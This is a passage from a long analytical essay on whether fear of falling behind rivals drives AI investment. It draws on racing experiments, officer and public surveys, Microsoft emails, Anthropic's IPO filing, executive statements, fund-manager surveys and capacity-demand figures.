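Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much unsafe development people would have chosen without one. To test whether people slow down when a rival credibly stops, researchers could withdraw the rival halfway through the race.

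Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players imitate successful strategies. When the model's players respond strongly to payoffs, almost none of them choose unsafe development when the maximum risk is 90%, but real participants chose it more than half the time. The model fits the data best when payoffs have little influence and players often change strategy at random, so it adds little support for the theory that people race strategically.

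### Spending to catch up

Patent-race experiments are closer to AI investment in one respect, because players pay for progress whether they win or lose. Two players spend money to move towards a finish line, and the first to reach it takes the prize. In the standard theory, by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, the leader outspends the follower, and the follower gives up as the gap grows.

Zizzo (2002) tested this theory in *Racing with uncertainty* and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and as the gap widened, followers kept investing for longer than the theory predicts. Either fear of missing out or optimism would explain their persistence.

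Later experiments found more discouragement. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), players invested most when level, less when ahead and least when behind. *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes in the conditions should have decided whether competition lasted, but in most versions one player gained a lasting lead.

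These results suggest that the threat of falling behind motivates people more than being far behind does. If companies behave similarly, the pressure to match a rival should be greatest among firms of similar strength, and a firm that can no longer catch up should cut its budget. But Kassab and Xie also found that players invested more after a round in which they had gained knowledge from their rival. New methods spread quickly between AI developers, which may keep some of them competing when they would otherwise have given up.

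A follower can also gamble. Suppose a fund manager is five points behind a rival with one quarter left, and only the winner gets a bonus. A safe portfolio, like the one the rival holds, will gain two points. A risky portfolio will gain or lose ten points with equal odds. The risky portfolio returns less on average, but it gives the manager a 50% chance of the bonus instead of none. The leader can best protect the lead by buying the same risky portfolio, because the two funds then rise or fall together. A leading company might likewise copy a rival's bet even if it considers the bet a poor one.

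Experimental results are broadly consistent with this reasoning. In the studies that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people often took more risk when they had a low chance of winning or when the winner took most of the reward, although the results varied with the rules, the players' gender and their earlier wins and losses. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012), Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero report a similar pattern among professional weightlifters, who have to announce each weight before they try to lift it. Athletes just behind the leaders took the greatest risks, and those further down took fewer.

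### Paying more than an asset is worth

People also overpay in experiments without a race. In *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (1988), Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams had participants trade a share that paid random dividends with known odds. In a typical version, the dividend averaged 24 cents in each of 15 periods, after which the share was worthless. The share was therefore worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents less after each period. Prices still rose well above this value and then crashed in 14 of the 22 markets.

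A trader who pays $4 for a share worth $3 may expect to sell it for $5. Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott removed this motive in *Nonspeculative Bubbles in Experimental Asset Markets* (2001) by preventing buyers from reselling. Bubbles still appeared, so some participants were making mistakes. The researchers also concluded that people in ordinary asset-market experiments trade so much partly because they have nothing else to do. A laboratory bubble is therefore not necessarily evidence of fear of missing out.

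Bubbles in experimental markets are less common among traders who have taken part before, but competition can undo the benefit of experience. In *Asset Markets: How They Are Affected by Tournament Incentives for Individuals* (2000), Duncan James and Mark Isaac paid traders for outperforming one another, and prices departed from the share's value even when the traders were experienced. The traders knew what the share was worth, but their pay gave them a reason to care more about their rank. Fund managers whose clients judge them against a stock index have a similar incentive to own AI shares they think are too expensive.

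### Telling officers and voters about a rival

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey experiment with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces draw their future generals and admirals. Nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 usable ratings, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*. Each officer read descriptions of nine imaginary AI systems in a large war against a peer adversary and rated how much they trusted each one. Lushenko randomly varied nine of the systems' features, including which other country had adopted the technology (China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia).

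Adoption by a rival had no significant effect on trust, which averaged about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 whichever country had the technology. By comparison, the highest level of civilian casualties reduced trust by 0.31, and the highest level of precision raised it by 0.11.

This is only weak evidence that officers are indifferent to rivals. Each country appeared in about one scenario in six, so Lushenko could have missed a small effect. In every scenario, some other country had the technology and the United States was fighting a peer adversary. The experiment therefore compared rivals with friendly countries, but never with a world in which nobody else had the system. Trusting a system is also different from wanting to buy it. One officer wrote that if China had adopted a technology, it might also have developed ways to defeat that technology. An officer who reasons like this could trust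 the system less because China has it, and still want the United States to buy one for the same reason.

Few experiments have studied officers, and Lushenko describes this study as the first on their trust in AI during a crisis. In a follow-up survey, nearly 500 officer cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems.

War games give officials and experts more time to react to one another. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game about the future of AI and describes AI races as destabilising. Its evidence is what facilitators noticed, and there were no comparison groups playing without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the players' behaviour was caused by rivalry.

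In a survey experiment with 2,500 Americans, *AI on the Battlefield?* found that respondents were more likely to support lethal autonomous weapons after learning that rivals or allies were already developing them. Fear is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an ally's weapons pose little threat. Some people may take another country's programme as a sign that the weapons work or are acceptable, which would be closer to herding. Learning about other countries' programmes had no effect on support for international cooperation to limit such weapons.

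In a Gallup poll, 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons, and 53% supported it if other nations developed them first (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). But Gallup appears to have asked the same people both questions, and the second may have prompted some of them to change their answer.

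The kind of enemy seems to matter less. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues told people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that the opponent was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. They found no significant difference in support.

### From volunteers to boards and ministries

Participants in the AI race experiment received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn at most £5 more. Some may have taken risks for fun, which a company's board is less likely to do when investing $100 billion. The results from weightlifters are some evidence that professionals competing for large rewards can behave similarly, but a failed lift is a much smaller loss than a failed company.

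Holding high office may change how people respond less than one would expect. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer compared experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups usually responded in similar ways. The public's reaction to foreign weapons is therefore somewhat more informative about how officials would react, although the officers in Lushenko's study did not share that reaction.

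Boards and ministries also decide as groups, and groups may be more prone to racing than individuals. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Tim Wildschut and colleagues, 2003) reviewed experiments based on the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, and found that groups competed more than individuals did, partly because they expected worse behaviour from other groups. Experiments on individuals could therefore understate how strongly two companies or two defence ministries would react to each other.

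However, the volunteers had two minutes to choose between two speeds, whereas a company's board can take months to decide and can choose to build in stages, rent capacity or buy a share of the rival it fears. Fear of missing out might therefore lead one company to build a data centre and another to buy part of an AI developer.

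## What executives and investors say about their motives

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. A month earlier, two of its leaders had discussed the reasons by email. Evidence this direct is rare. Executives often explain their AI spending, but usually to people whose approval, money or business they need.

One way to weigh such explanations is by what the speaker risked if they were false. An executive who misleads colleagues in a private message may push the company into a bad decision. A company that offers shares to the American public may have to compensate investors if its offering document misstates or omits something important. Fraud law also covers what executives tell shareholders on earnings calls, but gives them a good deal of protection when they talk about the future. People who answer anonymous surveys risk nothing, so they can be candid or careless.

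### Private messages at Microsoft

On 12 June 2019, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates. Scott admitted that he had been dismissive of OpenAI and of Google's two AI laboratories while they competed to build systems that won games (Nadella and Scott, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, 2019). He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

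His main example was BERT, a Google language model. Microsoft had the design but still needed about six months to train the large version because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months before Microsoft started, which gave it a year to put BERT into its products and start on larger models. Scott could already see the effects in Google's search engine, which had just gained 10 percentage points on one measure of how well it answered questions, and in Gmail's auto-complete, which was becoming "scarily good". Looking into the gap with Google had left him "very, very worried", and he judged Microsoft to be several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella replied the same day that the email explained "why I want us to do this", and copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer.

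This is strong evidence that fear of falling behind played a part, because Scott was writing to the people who controlled the money and compared Microsoft with Google in detail. His examples came from search and email, where the two companies compete for the same users, so the motive that best fits his argument is defending market share.

The email does not show that fear decided the matter. Nadella's reply suggests that he already wanted the deal, so Scott may have given him an argument for it rather than his original reason. Redactions hide most of the email after the first page and could cover a forecast of profits. Nadella also wrote that Microsoft would make sure its infrastructure staff delivered, and he may have hoped that a demanding customer like OpenAI would force Microsoft to build the systems Scott said it lacked. The $1 billion investment was less than 1% of Microsoft's revenue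 that year. A company can spend that much as insurance against a danger it considers unlikely, so the email is weak evidence of why Microsoft planned to spend about $175 billion in 2026.

Court records probably overrepresent fear compared with the company files they come from, because lawyers have less use for a routine memo about customer orders. The email became public through the Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, as Confino (2024) explains in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*. Its exhibit number begins with "DX", the usual prefix for a defendant's exhibit, so Google's lawyers probably chose it. It would have supported Google's argument that it won users by having better products.

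More Microsoft documents emerged in May 2026 from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. Musk's lawyer presented an email from April 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI. GeekWire reported that Nadella wrote in the email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In the 1980s IBM built a successful personal computer but left the operating system to Microsoft, then a small supplier, which went on to earn far more from it.

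The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'* concludes that Nadella invested because he believed Microsoft would otherwise become irrelevant. The comparison with IBM supports a narrower reading, that he worried about depending on OpenAI. IBM moved quickly into personal computers but let another company own the most valuable part. Fear of dependence was as much a reason to bargain for rights to OpenAI's technology as to give it more money. Nadella's testimony fits this reading. He called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers, and he said he had wanted to keep access to the intellectual property and preserve Microsoft's own expertise.

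Microsoft also planned for profit. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the figure as a target. It may have been a ceiling, since the agreement capped Microsoft's returns at the time and a footnote in the memo provided for a 20% annual increase from 2025.

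Microsoft's investment could make sense without any fear of a rival, even though $92 billion was the most it could receive. If Microsoft would receive either that amount or nothing, it needed only a 14% chance of success to break even on average. If the money took ten years to arrive and Microsoft wanted a return of 10% a year, it needed a chance of about 37%. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. He had a reason to stress the risk, because Musk was accusing Microsoft of profiting from a charity.

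Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). It bought a small stake and invested more after seeing what OpenAI produced, as a firm would if it wanted the option to decide later. A company in a panic about Google might have spent more at the start. Fear of Google may explain why Microsoft wanted that option in 2019, and the expected return seems enough to explain why it invested more in 2023.

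### Anthropic's offering document

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public share offering, in which it had to describe the main risks to its business. Several of these concern its rivals. Anthropic wrote that it depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (computing capacity) and competes for it with some of the world's richest technology companies (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also build AI products, so they might serve their own needs first or learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders. Anthropic has therefore begun to lease capacity in data centres set up for its own use. This spending is a response to rivals, but it addresses the danger that they will cut off Anthropic's computing capacity, which is a separate problem from a rival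 moving faster.

In an earlier draft of the prospectus, Anthropic also said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Its revenue gives this claim some support, since more than 80% of it in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, as TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports. If Anthropic released nothing for six months while its rivals continued, all its models would be at least six months old, and models that old now bring in less than a fifth of its revenue.

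The number measures what Anthropic might lose by stopping alone. If every developer stopped, customers would have nothing newer to move to, and most would presumably keep paying for the models they had. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow its most advanced work only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own research. If that reading is right, Anthropic has come close to saying that it would slow down too if its rivals credibly stopped, whereas a company that cared only about winning the market would want to carry on alone.

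But risk factors are weak evidence of motive. They list what could harm an investment, which doesn't explain why managers made the investment. Companies must disclose them, and lawyers draft them to protect the company from lawsuits, so they tend to include every danger anyone can think of. Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing, compared with 38 pages in the prospectus for Musk's SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says long lists are common. Restaurants and shoe manufacturers also warn of intense competition.

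The contracts that Anthropic had to disclose reveal more, because it will have to pay for them. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, and it has since added about $245 billion, including leases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Cancellable and planned deals bring the total to roughly $800 billion. In June, customers were under contract to pay Anthropic only about $10.8 billion in future, according to Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, so its minimum commitments were about 25 times its contracted revenue. Many of those customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice.

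Some of this gap is unavoidable. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so it has to rely on forecasts, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. From early 2027, it can leave its deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, at 90 days' notice.

Anthropic wrote that its customers have consistently wanted more computing than it has. Yet Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, while at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic had cared only about present demand, it would have given more of its chips to the customers who were waiting. It used those chips to develop new models instead, either to keep customers from leaving for a rival or because it expected the new models to earn more. The filing does not show which, and because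 new models replace old ones so quickly, the two reasons may be nearly the same.

### The reasons executives give in public

The best-known public statement of the fear of missing out came from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet. On an earnings call in July 2024, he argued that investing too little was a far greater risk for Alphabet than investing too much, and added that the company could find other uses for any spare capacity. In an interview that month, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that companies might be overbuilding but that their decision to do so was rational, because those that fell behind would be badly placed for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. In September 2025 he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that investing too little was still the greater risk.

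A company with no rivals could make the same calculation as Pichai, even though these remarks sound like admissions of fear of missing out. Suppose demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 units of capacity. Each idle unit costs the company $1, and so does each unit it needs but doesn't have. The company should build until the next unit is as likely to stand idle as to be needed, which happens at 50 units. If each missing unit costs $3 instead, it should build 75, because another unit is worth building until its chance of standing idle reaches 75%.

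Whether the extra 25 units are defensive depends on why a shortage costs $3. They are defensive if the cost comes from disappointed customers moving to a rival and staying there. But if the sales are simply very profitable, a monopolist would build the extra units too. Zuckerberg's reason was closer to defence, since he spoke of being behind, while Pichai's could be either.

The same arithmetic explains why a company facing the same rivals might hold back. If an idle unit costs $9, because unpaid bills could bankrupt the company, and a shortage still costs $3, it should build only 25 units. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued roughly this in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why he did not buy more computing if AGI was imminent. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said he could not buy $1 trillion of computing a year for 2027, even though revenue might grow fast enough to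 pay for it, because nothing could save the company from bankruptcy if revenue came to $800 billion instead. He preferred to risk leaving some customers unserved, and he accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", slang for acting recklessly because you only live once.

Amodei had made a milder version of this argument two months earlier. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reports that he described a "real dilemma", because data centres take years to set up and nobody knows how quickly AI's economic value will grow. Anthropic was spending less than some competitors, so the argument made its smaller budget look prudent to investors and lenders. Its later commitments don't contradict him outright. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, which is about a tenth of the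 sum he ruled out but more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter rate. A leader who fears bankruptcy can still place very large bets when sales are growing this fast, or when rivals are buying up the supply.

By 2026 the hyperscalers' executives were talking mostly about customer demand. In July Alphabet raised its spending forecast for the year from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. Anat Ashkenazi, its chief financial officer, attributed the increase mainly to faster delivery of capacity to meet growing demand. On Amazon's earnings call that quarter, Andy Jassy said he expected the company's capacity shortage to continue through 2027 and called the demand it already had for 2028 "striking", Hindustan Times reported.

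Investors can later compare such statements with revenue, which gives executives a reason not to invent them. But executives can use the word "demand" loosely. Customers want more of almost anything at a lower price, so a shortage at today's prices doesn't prove that they would pay enough to cover the cost of new data centres. Executives also have a reason to cite demand, because shareholders may be less willing to fund spending driven by fear of a rival than spending to serve waiting customers. Talk of a shortage can help sales too, by encouraging customers to sign long contracts early. Some of the largest customers are AI developers in which Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft own stakes.

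A company can build the same data centre both to meet demand and to keep up with rivals. If Amazon turns customers away, they may go to Microsoft, so Jassy could be building to prevent that as well as to earn the revenue. This makes the shift from Pichai's argument in 2024 to Ashkenazi's in 2026 hard to interpret. Customers may have arrived in the meantime, as sales figures suggest. But shareholders had also become less patient with spending that lacked an obvious buyer, so an executive still afraid of falling behind would have had good reason to stop mentioning that fear.

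The earlier argument was useful too. An executive who warns that some of the money may be wasted has an excuse if it is. In a game of chicken, the warning might also persuade rivals to yield.

Pichai has given a third reason. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he compared AI to the industrial revolution, but ten times faster and ten times larger, according to Futurism. Someone who believes this could justify enormous spending even with no competitors. The belief is also convenient for anyone whose spending has yet to pay off, because poor quarterly results wouldn't disprove it. Jensen Huang, who has an even plainer interest as head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors the same week that AI investment was only beginning.

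Journalists often cite rivalry as a motive when the company itself hasn't. Meta said its plan to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares would support "emerging AI opportunities" in its apps, its AI agent and its data-centre business. Mint's *Meta Platform seeks to raise $95 billion through stock offering* added that Meta had been buying chips and data centres to compete better with OpenAI and Anthropic. That explanation may well be right, given how far Meta trails the leading developers, but Meta didn't give it, and the company's own phrase is vague enough to fit almost any motive.

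### Chief executives who buy AI

Chief executives may admit to fear of falling behind more readily in anonymous surveys than on earnings calls. IBM (2025), with the research firm Oxford Economics, surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries and 24 industries between February and April 2025. Of these, 64% acknowledged that the risk of falling behind drives investment in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. Only 37% agreed that it is better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" in adopting technology.

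The two answers are compatible because the first describes what companies do and the second concerns what they ought to do. At least 27% of the chief executives must have acknowledged the pressure without endorsing speed that leads to mistakes. Many of them seem to regard the fear as an outside pressure on their companies that they would prefer to resist.

The 64% figure is easy to overinterpret. IBM's wording refers to "some technologies", which need not include AI, and a chief executive could agree because of one small trial. The figure is a share of executives, not of spending, so it can't show how much of their spending comes from fear. Other answers in the survey suggest ordinary financial calculation. For example, 65% said they choose uses of AI based on expected return, and 85% expected their investments in AI for efficiency and cost savings to have paid off by 2027. However, only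 25% of their AI projects had delivered the return they had hoped for.

IBM also sells AI and advice on adopting it. In the study's foreword, its vice-chairman, Gary Cohn, wrote that leaders who don't use AI are making "a conscious business decision not to compete". The finding that most chief executives feel pressure to keep up supports that sales pitch. It may also add to the pressure, because executives who read it learn that their peers are hurrying.

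Most of the respondents run companies that buy AI and don't build frontier models, so the survey cannot show why Amazon or Meta spends what it does. But if a bank buys an AI service because it fears falling behind other banks, the purchase appears in a hyperscaler's accounts as customer demand. Jassy could therefore be truthful about his customers' demand even if part of it came from fear of missing out. Such demand may also be less durable, because a bank that bought the service to keep up and then found little use for it could cancel as soon as its competitors did.

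### Fund managers who distrust the boom and own it

In November 2025, for the first time in two decades, more fund managers in Bank of America's monthly survey said companies were investing too much than said they were investing too little (Fortune, 2025). The gap was 20 percentage points. The bank attributed the rise in this view to the size and financing of the AI boom, according to The DESK's *Investor Demand*.

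The survey of 6–12 February 2026 covered 190 managers with $512 billion of assets, though not all of them answered every question. According to Futurism, 35% of 162 managers said companies were over-investing, but the exact figure is uncertain. Cingari (2026), in *AI Spending Bubble Fear Just Hit An All-Time High, BofA Survey Shows*, puts it at nearly a third, and interactive investor's *Why fund managers are 'uber-bullish' despite AI concerns* gives 35% as the share who wanted companies to strengthen their balance sheets. All three sources report that the share who saw over-investment was a record.

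| Survey | Companies are over-investing | An AI bubble is the biggest risk | What else the managers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Net 20% | 45% | Cash was a very low 3.7% of their portfolios |
| February 2026 | 35% | 25% | They were "uber-bullish", in the bank's phrase |
| June 2026 | – | 28% | A net 38% held more shares than their benchmarks, down from 50% |
| July 2026 | – | 45% | Only 28% expected companies to cut capital spending in 2026 |
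| November 2026 | 38% | – | On balance, they still held more technology shares than their benchmarks |

The net figure in the first row can't be compared directly with the others in its column. Fear of a bubble also varies a lot from month to month, partly because the managers choose it from a list, so a scare about inflation or war can lower it without making anyone more confident in AI.

The managers stayed invested despite their distrust. In November 2025, 54% of them named the seven largest American technology companies as the market's most crowded investment, and the managers' holdings of shares were the furthest above their benchmarks since February, according to investingLive's *BofA FMS* (2025). *Why fund managers are still bullish* (Baxter, 2026) reports that they remained "steadfastly bullish" in June 2026.

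An investor can believe that companies are building too much and still have reason to own shares in the boom. Suppliers of chips and equipment profit from overbuilding while it lasts. Holding an asset that you expect to crash can also be profitable. Suppose AI shares rise by 25% a year until a crash halves their price, and the chance of a crash in any year is one in four. A manager who is certain that the crash will eventually come can still expect to earn about 6% by holding the shares for one more year.

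Career pressure gives fund managers a reason to own the shares apart from expected profit. In the same example, there is a 42% chance that no crash comes for three years, during which the shares would nearly double. If the shares made up a third of the index against which clients judge a manager, a manager who owned none would fall about 8 percentage points behind in the first year. Many clients would leave before a crash proved the manager right. Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison found evidence of this pressure in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999). Young managers were more likely than older ones to lose their jobs after poor results, and they held more conventional portfolios.

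Pressure to match a benchmark doesn't fully explain the managers' answers to Bank of America. A manager who only wanted to avoid blame would hold about as many technology shares as the index does, and on balance these managers held more. Some may have been trying to catch up with colleagues who were ahead of the index, but the simplest explanation is that they expected the shares to keep rising for a while. Managers were not asked why they held the shares. Asking how much they would own if nobody compared them with an index would reveal more about their motives.

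### Venture and sovereign funds

Venture investors seldom have to explain their decisions in public, so the best evidence of their motives is how they behave when a sought-after company raises money. In September 2025 Anthropic set out to raise $5 billion and raised $13 billion, at a valuation of $183 billion. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) reports that investors were "scrambling" to take part and that the company named 19 of them.

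Weber and Renbarger attribute the scramble for Anthropic shares to the company's growth, though such a scramble looks like fear of missing out. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $1 billion in January, and the company forecast $9 billion by December. With growth like that, investors might have wanted shares even if they had never heard of one another. The offer was also limited in time and in the number of investors, so anyone who wanted shares had to hurry.

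Nadella testified that other potential investors had passed on OpenAI before Microsoft backed it, Quartz reported. He was defending Microsoft's conduct and had a reason to make its decision look brave. If he was right, though, investors passed over one AI developer when it had little revenue and crowded into another when its revenue was growing rapidly. Herding would produce that pattern, because each investor waits for others to move first, but so would ordinary caution, because the later investors had much better evidence. The case for herding would be clearer if investors had paid high prices for developers with no revenue simply because others were doing so.

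Sovereign funds have said even less about their motives, but one company that sought their money has explained why. In July 2025 Wired obtained a message in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf states. He disliked the idea of enriching authoritarian rulers, but said the company would go ahead because the region had at least $100 billion to invest and staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. Amodei did not expect to publish the message and it reflected badly on him, so it is better evidence of his fear of falling behind than anything he said on a podcast. It is much weaker evidence of the funds' motives. A government that invests in an AI developer may want a profit, early access to the technology or data centres on its own soil, whether or not a neighbouring state is investing too.

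## What spending, demand and share prices show

Executives risk far more by spending $200 billion in a year than by explaining their motives in public. Wachter and Wachter infer what companies believe from their spending, and their calculation is the strongest case that fear is not its main cause. They find that AI must have become about 2.7 times more productive for the five hyperscalers' investment to make sense.

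### The productivity gain that would justify the spending

In the model, a company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover its wear and the return that investors require. If AI becomes twice as productive, the company wants twice as much equipment. Its purchases therefore reveal how large a gain it believes in. The calculation has three steps:

1. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, and equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, they owned $620 billion of it.
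2. From 2024 to 2027 they will spend about $2,452 billion.
3. Suppose productivity rises to *g* times its old level. The companies first replace a quarter of the old stock and expand it to *g* times its size. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. The total is 620 × (1.75*g* − 0.75), which equals 2,452 when *g* is 2.69.

If the true gain is smaller, the investment loses money. The result does not depend on the return investors require, because that return affects the old and new stocks equally. The result may be too low, since cautious managers invest less than their beliefs would justify.

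One weakness is that $1,090 billion of the total is Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027, a year for which no company had published a formal budget. The same formula applied to 2024–2026 alone gives a gain of about 2 times.

The assumption that companies maximise their value matters more. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the same spending could come from a bubble, or from a race in which the market shares that companies expect to win add up to more than the whole market. If investment were 1.5 times the efficient level, as in the cautious version of the BIS contest model, the efficient part would imply a gain of only 1.9 times. If it were three times the efficient level, the implied gain would be 1.2 times, and most of the spending that looks like optimism about AI would be due to rivalry.

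Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company, as if each expected to be the sole survivor and ignored its rivals. The implied gains are 2.0 times for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. But a company can also want more equipment because it expects to take customers from others. Oracle's cloud business started small, so it could grow sixfold by taking Amazon's customers, even if AI became no more productive.

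### Too high, driven by rivals, or irrational

Critics of the spending often combine three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending is too high | Equipment stands idle or earns less than it costs | Equipment is full at prices that cover its cost |
| Rivals drive the spending | Budgets rise after a rival's announcement while the company's own orders stay flat | Budgets follow the company's own orders |
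| The spending is irrational | Managers ignore what they know, or reject a better option | Decisions fit what managers knew and what rivals were likely to do |

Spending can be too high, driven by rivals, or irrational without being the other two. If businesses turn out to want much less AI in 2030 than anyone could reasonably have predicted, spending will have been too high, but neither irrational nor necessarily driven by rivals. In a contest, spending can be both too high and driven by rivals without being irrational. Revenue mainly helps test whether spending is too high, and comparisons between companies mainly help test whether rivals drive it. Irrationality is the hardest to test from outside, because it depends on forecasts that companies keep private.

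### Revenue, orders and shortages

Cloud sales in the third quarter of 2026 suggest that customers want the capacity. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and its operating income more than tripled, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Revenue from Microsoft's Azure cloud service grew 48%, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). The three companies could not all have grown so fast mainly by taking customers from one another.

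Anthropic's revenue reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.6 billion a year earlier, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Eyes $1.4 Trillion IPO, but Can AI Growth Justify the Cost?* (2026). More than 11,900 customers were spending at an annual rate of at least $100,000, up from about 950 in September 2025. Jessica Wachter told Barron's, in an article Mint republished, that growth like this already shows people will pay for AI, and that the developers they pay are the hyperscalers' customers.

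Companies' behaviour also suggests a real shortage of capacity. Alphabet is renting capacity from other companies even though it expects this to reduce its profit margins, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Microsoft spent less than analysts expected in the quarter because suppliers delivered some capacity late, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Google Cloud's profit margin widened to 36.2%, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. A company with idle data centres would more likely cut prices to fill them, which would shrink its margin.

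Demand for the next few years is less certain. Order backlogs, which count future revenue under signed contracts, are very large. CoreWeave alone had $132.5 billion on 30 September, according to *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026). But a backlog can exaggerate demand when supplies are short. A customer that needs 100 chips and expects to receive half its order may order 200, then cancel the excess when the shortage ends. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* identifies such double ordering as a risk for chipmakers.

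A contract's value also depends on how much the customer can pay. OpenAI's commitments of about $750 billion run to the end of the decade and make up much of the order books of Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. Spread evenly over four years, they would cost nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times OpenAI's current revenue. That revenue was barely higher in late November than two months before, and almost 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien nach dem OpenAI-Schock*. Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter growth also slowed, from 145% in the second quarter to a still very fast 45% in the third.

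The price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents, according to calculations by the research firm Morningstar reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A Morningstar analyst expects total spending on AI to hold up even if prices fall another 90%, provided usage keeps growing at its current pace. A data centre built for 2028 therefore has to handle far more usage than one built for 2026 to earn as much, unless its chips are correspondingly cheaper to run.

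Use by ordinary companies also lags behind the revenue figures. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score large American companies' use of AI from their annual filings. In 2025, 11% had built AI deeply into their business, and another 10% used it in production. Two-thirds of this 21% were technology companies. Companies that used more AI did not have higher revenue per employee. Many buyers may be keeping up with competitors and have yet to benefit, but the benefits may also take years to appear. The filings predate most of the growth in AI revenue in 2026.

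### How much of the demand suppliers pay for

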